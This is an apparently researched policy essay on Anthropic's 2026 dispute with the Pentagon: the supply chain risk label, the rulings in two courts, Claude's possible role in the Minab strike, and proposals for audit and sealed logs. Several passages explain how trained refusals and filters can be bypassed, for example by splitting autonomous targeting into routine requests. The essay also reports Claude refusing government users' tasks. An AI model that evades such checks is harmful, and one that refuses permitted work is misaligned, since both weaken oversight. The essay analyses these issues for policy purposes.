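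That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal platform for AI tools. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. From December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft contract language by email. Hegseth's January strategy made "any lawful use" the standard for all the Pentagon's AI contracts.

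Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. According to an account that the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. It is hard to reconcile labeling Claude's supplier a risk with treating Claude as essential enough to compel its supply.

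Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the label and barred anyone who does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Missiles hit the school in Minab about eleven hours after Trump's order. Because of the phase-out, Claude was still in the software American forces were using that morning.

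Michael's four-page memo justifying the label came afterwards, dated 2 March, and Anthropic received formal notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its components 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. Vincent (2026) reported on 11 September, in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that the move was taking a little longer.

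### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two statutes. Both allow the Pentagon to exclude a supplier that might sabotage or subvert its systems, but they define the risk differently:

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose sabotage counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
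| Decision | Label unlawful, 27 August | Label lawful by 2 to 1, 25 September |
| Reason for the label, according to the court | Retaliation for criticism | Refusal of an essential contract term |
| What is pending | Government's appeal in the Ninth Circuit | Request for rehearing by the full court |

The Pentagon had an easier case in Washington because the second statute was worded more broadly, but the courts also emphasised different facts. In California, Judge Rita Lin relied on undisputed evidence that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin concluded that the only remaining argument specific to Anthropic was distrust, which came mainly from the company's public criticism. She found violations of free speech and due process.

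In the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that relying on Claude was a risk. He pointed to the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude before delivery, which had stopped it from performing tasks for government users more than once. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority as saying that the President and the Secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks".

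These findings can both be true, because a company can train a model to refuse some requests and then be unable to change it once it is deployed. Lin's ruling describes one such refusal, which occurred while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. It is less clear that the refusals justify singling out Anthropic, because other AI companies also train their models to refuse requests. If refusals are enough for the label, the government could probably apply it to any of them.

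*D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, warned that the ruling leaves contractors more uncertain. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026) reported that 17 former officials from both parties said the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic meets the statute's definition of a supply chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

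On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would agree to do so, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The Ninth Circuit had paused the government's appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled, and that appeal was open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

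Both rulings therefore appear to stand in early December 2026. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. It can't enforce Hegseth's wider ban, so a company that builds aircraft for the Air Force may still use Claude for its commercial business. Neither court decided whether Anthropic's two restrictions are a good idea, and Lin stressed that the Pentagon is free to choose another vendor.

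### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon argues that elected officials, not suppliers, should decide how the country fights, within the law. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, as saying that military control belongs to the President and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". Some technology executives have held a similar view. When Microsoft employees protested against an Army contract in 2019, chief executive Satya Nadella said the company would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedoms. Voters can remove a president but have no say over Anthropic's board, and a company with the power to forbid harmful military uses could also block necessary ones.

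A phrase like "lethal autonomous warfare" also poses a practical problem, because it has no agreed boundary and the parties could end up arguing about it in the middle of an operation. Michael said in court that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception. If so, this would have been unworkable for missile defence, where a ship may have 80 seconds to respond. According to Lawfare, government lawyers also argued that undisclosed guardrails could put troops and civilians at risk.

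Michael's other example is weaker. He said an Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor about Claude's use during an operation. The record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about law, morality or performance, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the label that the company didn't object to that use.

Dependence on one supplier is a serious problem even if the supplier behaves well. The Pentagon needed about seven months to move its classified work off Claude, during a war. A bankruptcy or a hostile takeover could have forced the same move at a worse time. That is a reason to have several suppliers and software that can switch between models, whatever the contract terms, but it does not explain why a contractor should stop using Claude for unrelated work.

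Congress has not decided when a conventional weapon may kill without a human decision, and the Secretary of Defense can rewrite the directive that covers these weapons. In practice, a contract that permits "any lawful use" therefore leaves much of that decision to the department that wants to use the model. If Congress had decided the question, a supplier's private rule would look presumptuous.

### Anthropic's case

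In his statement of 26 February, Amodei said that partly autonomous weapons, like those in Ukraine, are vital to defending democracies, and that fully autonomous ones may prove critical. He objected to using current models in fully autonomous weapons because he considered them not reliable enough, and said Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon improve them. In an email of 15 January, he wrote that the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models fail, not from "second-guessing" how the military conducts operations.

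On this view, the restriction is like a helicopter's weight limit, which the manufacturer sets because it knows when the rotor will fail, while the Army still decides where to fly. The comparison works best for rare errors, which only extensive testing reveals. At the Iran war's average of about 340 targets a day, a model that acted alone and identified targets correctly 99% of the time would attack three or four wrong ones a day. If reviewers caught 70% of these errors before an attack, the number would fall to about one.

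Anthropic's argument on surveillance is different. It said that existing law was not written to address the kind of surveillance of Americans that AI makes possible, since software can combine more records than any staff could read. A more reliable model would make this problem worse.

Anthropic weakened its position by mixing engineering with values. Besides arguing about reliability, it told the court that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". If the limit on weapons is about reliability, the Pentagon could reasonably ask what test result would lift it, and Anthropic should have been able to name one. A limit based on values could stay in place however good the model became, which is closer to the veto that Hegseth complained about.

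NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* notes that the Pentagon has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose. If so, the restrictions would have limited it little in the short run, and the disagreement was mostly about who gets to set them. A sensible compromise would have been an agreed test for autonomous use, run by the Pentagon with Anthropic's technical advice. This would have addressed the concern about reliability without requiring anyone to call the company during an operation.

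### Employees and critics

Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter in February supporting Anthropic's two limits. Some also filed a brief for Anthropic in their personal capacities, which is unusual for employees of competitors. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March and said the company had not deliberated enough about surveillance and lethal autonomy. In April, hundreds of Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work, but the company signed its agreement. Similar pressure had pushed Google out of Maven in 2018. One likely reason it failed this time is that the Pentagon now has several other suppliers, so a company that refuses would lose more and disrupt the military less than before.

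OpenAI's critics focused on its reference to existing rules. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement lawyer at George Washington University, pointed out that the published text gives the company no independent right to forbid a lawful use. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's stated safeguards "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the business, but Tillipman's reading supports at least part of his complaint. After criticism of the surveillance terms, OpenAI added a clause within days against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, but it did not make a similar change to the weapons clause.

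Others find Anthropic's limits too narrow. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued that debates about dangerous AI had neglected the use of commercial models for intelligence and targeting. They wanted to keep military systems separate from such models. Anthropic's terms would allow software that selects targets by itself and leaves the attack to a person. Peter Asaro's proposed treaty could prohibit such software. Anthropic's terms would also allow mass surveillance of foreigners, which can produce the data used to compile a target list.

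These critics are right about where militaries mostly use AI today. But a narrow limit can still be valuable if it prevents a worse practice from starting, and a rule against fully autonomous weapons is easier to write than one that separates a good review from a bad one. However, a public argument over the narrow limit could make everything outside it look acceptable.

### The terms applied to Minab

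None of the suppliers' bans on autonomous weapons would have prevented the strike on the school in Minab, because a person apparently made the final decision. Claude's role in the target file, if any, is unknown. Even if Claude had summarised the file and recommended the building, Anthropic's terms would have permitted it, because that would not have been lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei had said the company never objected to particular operations, so it wasn't claiming a right to review individual targets.

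OpenAI's clause would have led to the same result, because a person kept the decision. Google's comes closest to covering the case, since it mentions target selection. The Pentagon could argue that the commander's approval was the appropriate oversight, and nothing in the reported wording contradicts that. A reviewer with no independent evidence would have satisfied all of these terms, but would miss an outdated record just as a fully autonomous weapon relying on it would.

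A contract that permits "any lawful use" of AI excludes its use in an unlawful strike. If the UN mission is right that the Minab strike was a war crime, any military use of AI for it fell outside such a contract. But planners who believe they are attacking a naval base also believe that their use of AI is lawful, so the term would not have stopped them. A supplier that wanted to claim a breach afterwards would need the target file, and would probably have to wait for the Pentagon's report.

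### What a clause on decision support would have to say

A useful clause would regulate the review and leave the choice of targets to the military. It could contain these terms:

- **Scope.** The clause applies whenever the system proposes, ranks, describes or summarises a possible target, even if a person approves the strike.
- **Evidence.** Before approval, a named person confirms the target's current use from dated evidence that is independent of both the system's output and the record it read.
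- **Display.** Next to each recommendation, the system shows the date and source of the newest evidence of how the site is used.
- **Testing.** Before the system enters service, and after every change of model, the Pentagon measures how many planted wrong targets its reviewers catch. The files include buildings whose use has changed.
- **Records.** The Pentagon keeps the inputs, the outputs and the model version for every target it strikes.
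- **Suspension.** A Pentagon test office outside the operational command suspends this use if reviewers fail the test, or after credible evidence of grave civilian harm from a related fault.

The evidence term is the most likely to have saved the school, since any recent satellite image would have shown the playground. The display term would have helped an approver who had time to read the display. The other terms matter more over a whole campaign than for a single building.

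A test also needs a threshold that accounts for chance. If the threshold is 70% of 200 planted files, a team whose true catch rate is exactly 70% will fail almost half the time. With a threshold of 60%, that team would fail about one test in a thousand, and a team whose true rate is 50% would pass about three in a thousand. A headquarters could hardly plant 200 files during the first week of a war, so most of the testing has to happen in peacetime exercises.

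This draft meets the Pentagon's main objection, because no one has to call the supplier during an operation and the military decides when to suspend the system. It also avoids the phrase "appropriate human oversight", which each side can interpret as it likes. The drawbacks are that analysts would have more work and the target list would be shorter on the first day. Missile defence would need an exemption from the evidence term.

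The contract for the Maven Smart System is probably a better place for the clause than a model supplier's contract. Nearly every target passes through Maven whichever model is running, while a supplier's terms apply only where the military uses its model. If nobody ran Claude on the Minab file, no clause in Anthropic's contract could have protected the school, because the outdated record would have reached the commander through other software.

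A single company also has little bargaining power when its competitors accept "any lawful use". Hegseth's policy stops suppliers from imposing their own limits, but the Pentagon can still write such requirements itself, as it does for missile reliability. Congress could make these requirements mandatory by adding them to the House provision on software that shapes targeting recommendations. Every supplier would then have to meet the same conditions, and none would lose a contract for proposing them.

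## Checking whether a company's restrictions hold in use

Even a well-written clause on targeting works only if someone can detect a breach and act on it. The AI company that agreed to the clause is usually badly placed to do either. In the Maven Smart System, for example, the company's model runs inside Palantir's software on classified networks, so the company may never learn what users asked the model.

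### What a supplier can see, change and switch off

The best evidence comes from declarations by Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public sector, which the government did not rebut in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The court used them to describe what happens after Anthropic hands a model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. Anthropic can't alter the model, shut it down or read the prompts. To update the model, it has to train a complete replacement rather than patch it like ordinary software. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test the replacement on prompts that imitate real tasks. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise the tests, and the Pentagon decides whether to install the new version. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company told the appeals court in Washington much the same in April 2026, including that it had no "kill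 switch".

Claude Gov, the version for national security users, includes a monitoring tool. It records a risk score for prompts, but it can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. In the commercial version, Anthropic's safeguards can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Anthropic therefore supervises ordinary business customers more closely than it does a targeting cell.

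OpenAI says it has kept more control. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a "safety stack" that the company runs itself. The stack includes classifiers, which are programs that check whether a use is permitted, and OpenAI can update them. Its engineers and safety researchers with security clearances also work on the project. OpenAI says this lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines.

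| | Claude on the Pentagon's networks | OpenAI's models under the February agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Reading prompts | Anthropic can't | OpenAI runs classifiers, but doesn't say what its staff can read |
| Changing the system | Anthropic can offer a new model, which the Pentagon tests and approves | OpenAI can update the classifiers |
| Switching it off | Anthropic can't | OpenAI can end the contract after a breach, but doesn't say whether it could stop the model at once |

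The evidence for the left-hand column is better. The government had a strong reason to contradict Anthropic's account in court but produced no evidence against it, whereas OpenAI published its own account to defend a deal it had just signed.

### Contract terms and trained refusals

Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon is, in Judge Lin's words, "a purely contractual limit". The company can object to a breach if it hears of one, most likely from a journalist, a leak or Palantir. It can also ask how its technology is being used, but when an Anthropic executive asked a software vendor such a question, the Pentagon held it against the company. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) says media reports in the court record describe Anthropic raising concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the January 2026 capture of Venezuela's president,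 Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding.

At a July hearing in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, the government's lawyer argued that it isn't any company executive's place to question how and why the military uses the company's technology, according to the live notes in Parloff (2026). If that view prevails, a purely contractual limit will be close to unenforceable, because a supplier that can't read prompts has few ways other than asking to find out about a breach.

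Refusals trained into a model work without the company having access to the deployed system, because they are part of the model wherever it runs. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit notes that Anthropic has disabled Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and also trains it on broader principles. Trained refusals work best when the request itself shows that the use is forbidden, as a question about making a nerve agent usually does. They work less well when the request doesn't reveal its purpose, since an analyst might ask for a description of each building in a compound to plan either a strike or a rescue.

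Autonomous warfare is especially hard to prevent this way. The appeals court describes how Claude could identify a military target, determine that the criteria for an attack are met and launch the weapon. But a developer could ask Claude to identify the target in one request and assess the criteria in another, then use ordinary software to launch the weapon. Claude would receive two routine requests for analysis. The software around the model determines whether a commander reviews the answers before the launch, and Claude has no reliable way to check.

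### Filters, cloud supply and cleared staff

A filter outside the model is easier to adjust, since the supplier can update it without training a new model, but it can raise many false alarms. Suppose a headquarters sends 100,000 requests, 10 of which break the contract, and the filter catches 95% of forbidden requests but also flags 1% of permitted ones. It will flag nine or ten breaches and about 1,000 legitimate requests. If it blocks whatever it flags, some of the legitimate requests it stops may be urgent. If it only reports what it flags, somebody with a clearance has to read about 1,000 classified exchanges to find the breaches. For a wartime headquarters, a filter that only reports seems the better choice, although it can't prevent a breach.

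Supplying a model only through the cloud keeps it on servers where the supplier's filter can run beside it, but doesn't guarantee that the supplier can see how the model is used. Cloud companies also handle Claude for the Pentagon, and Anthropic can't read the prompts. Despite OpenAI's claim, cloud-only supply doesn't rule out fully autonomous weapons either, because a model on a distant server could choose a target and send the coordinates to a missile.

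Cleared staff can notice things that a filter would miss, such as a unit that has stopped reviewing the model's answers. But a security clearance doesn't entitle anyone to see every operation, and a few engineers can't watch thousands of users. An engineer who saw a breach might also be unable to describe it to the managers who would have to decide what to do, if those managers don't have clearances. OpenAI hasn't published how many people it has in these roles or who they can report to.

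### Withdrawing the model

OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms, but that it doesn't expect this to happen. Anthropic can't switch off a model it has delivered, so it could only refuse to supply the next one.

Either company would find it hard to use this power responsibly in a war, because a sudden withdrawal could endanger troops, and civilians too if staff had to replace a working system in a hurry. Anthropic promised a handover that would not disrupt military operations, and later offered its models at nominal cost, with its engineers' support, for as long as the transition took. These promises were sensible, but they also left the Pentagon with little to fear from a withdrawal in the short run.

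The Pentagon is further reducing the threat of a supplier leaving by installing several models. CSIS quotes Emil Michael as saying that the department would never again be "single-threaded" on one model. A spare model protects the troops if a supplier leaves, but it also makes it easier for the Pentagon to ignore a supplier's complaint.

### Amodei's statement on Minab

In June 2026 Bloomberg asked Amodei about the strike on the school. He called it "a really terrible thing to happen", but said the use of Anthropic's models did not violate its policies. He said the principle is that "a human makes the final decision", and he thought the military had followed it. He also said "we don't know exactly how these models were used". Amnesty International USA quotes a firmer version: "a human made that final call, not Claude".

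American practice is for a commander to approve each planned target, so Amodei could reasonably infer that one did so here without knowing anything about Claude's part. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) therefore goes slightly too far in arguing that a company can't know whether the military obeyed the principle if it doesn't know how the military used the model. But Amodei's inference would rest on the military's account of how it works. Anthropic had not checked whether the Pentagon obeyed the principle that morning, and it had no records or other means of checking.

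Amodei could have given the same answer whether Claude had summarised the file, ranked the building or never seen either. A week before that report, Jack Shanahan, the former head of Project Maven, warned a Stanford workshop that putting Claude into the Maven system could dilute human judgment. "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?" he asked. Anthropic would need the file and the logs to answer that question for a single building.

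### What the government said about Grok

Outsiders learned more about Grok's military role from a lawsuit over air pollution than from Elon Musk's company, which makes it. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, had sued to stop the company from running gas turbines at a data centre in Mississippi. On 15 June the Justice Department asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the company "supports the Department of War's military operations".

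In an accompanying declaration quoted by Akram-Boshar, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said the department relies on versions of the company's commercial products called the Grok Gov Model. The officer said these run in the Maven Smart System to "support vital national security missions, including targeting" and intelligence, and that Grok has features found in no other leading model.

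The declaration is good evidence that the Pentagon uses Grok in its targeting software, because a senior official made it to a court. It is weaker evidence of what Grok does there, since "targeting" could mean proposing a building for attack or editing a report. It also describes the position in June, so it doesn't by itself show that Grok was in Maven on 28 February. The government had a reason to stress how much it needed the model, because it was trying to save the data centre.

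The government disclosed this because it helped its case. When Airwars asked whether AI had contributed to a civilian's death in Iraq, the military said it had no way of knowing. Checks that rely on voluntary disclosure will probably produce more statements about how useful a model is than about what went wrong.

### The military's objection

The Pentagon replies that a supplier able to enforce its own rules is itself a danger. In a March court filing quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*, it warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour before or during military operations. The fear is reasonable in principle, since people could die if a model stopped answering during an attack.

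Undisputed evidence shows that Anthropic can't shut Claude down during an operation, and the government soon changed its argument. A declaration of 17 March still warned that Anthropic might shut off access, but one dated a week later discussed only the risk in new versions. By July the government's lawyer was arguing that the army can take a rifle apart to check whether it meets the specifications but can't do this with an AI model, and that each new version is another chance to add a hidden restriction.

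The revised argument is stronger. Anthropic could answer that the Pentagon may keep the old version, but the appeals court said the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Testing a new version helps, but it can miss rare refusals. If the new version wrongly refused one in 2,000 urgent requests, a test with 1,000 such prompts would have about a 61% chance of missing the problem (0.9995 to the 1,000th power). With 10,000 prompts, that chance would fall below 1%. Larger tests and a second model in reserve would remove much of the danger without requiring anyone to trust the supplier.

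Anthropic's lawyer said that every leading AI model is opaque and that every developer has privileged access to its own. He added that a real saboteur would have agreed to all the Pentagon's terms and then tampered with the model. Both points seem right. The original objection arguably fits OpenAI better than Anthropic, since a company that runs and updates a filter might be able to interrupt a model during a war. The Pentagon accepted OpenAI's arrangement anyway. Perhaps the filter only reports and cannot block anything, or perhaps the Pentagon cared more about which company could interrupt the model than about whether a company could.

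The appeals court's ruling makes it riskier for a supplier to build enforcement of its restrictions into its model. The majority held that the legal definition of a supply chain risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Henderson, dissenting, would have required deception, and thought the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Unless the full court or the Supreme Court adopts her view, a company could face exclusion for building in a restriction, even openly.

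### An independent auditor or sealed logs

A government auditor outside the chain of command could check whether the military follows the supplier's restrictions. Its security-cleared staff could read the logs but could not alter the model or interrupt operations. The auditor would tell the supplier only whether the military had kept to the contract, so the supplier would not need access to operations.

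The Pentagon's Inspector General could check whether the restrictions hold, but the Secretary of Defense can legally stop that office from auditing sensitive operational plans, provided that Congress receives an explanation. The GAO is more independent because it works for Congress. It would need a law or a contract term guaranteeing access to the logs, since the Pentagon has little reason to share them voluntarily.

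Random checks would probably catch habitual breaches but miss isolated ones. If one session in 1,000 broke the terms, an auditor who read 3,000 random sessions would have a 95% chance of finding at least one breach. If the only breaches were 20 sessions from a single operation, out of a million sessions in total, the same sample would have only about a 6% chance of including any of them. The auditor should therefore also read the sessions with the highest risk scores, which Claude Gov already records, and everything connected with a suspected wrongful strike.

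Sealed logs would suit a military that won't accept routine inspection. The software would store an encrypted copy of the records needed to replay a decision, and nobody would read it unless there was credible evidence of a wrongful strike. Civil aviation restricts access to cockpit voice recordings in a similar way. American crash investigators can listen to them, but the law forbids investigators to release them to the public.

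The command under investigation should not control the key to the logs. Cryptographers can split a key into three parts so that opening the file takes any two of them. If the command, the Inspector General and the GAO each held a part, the two watchdogs could together open the logs over the command's objection, but neither could do so alone. The supplier would hold no part. The command could still evade this arrangement by working outside the software or switching off the recording, so the auditor would have to check regularly, without reading the contents, that the sealed files exist and cover every strike.

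After Minab, investigators with such logs could have established within days whether anyone had used Claude or Grok on the file for the school. They could have told Anthropic the answer without revealing the rest of the target list. Using either model would have been a breach only if a clause required recent, independent evidence of what the building was used for and the logs showed that nobody had looked at any.
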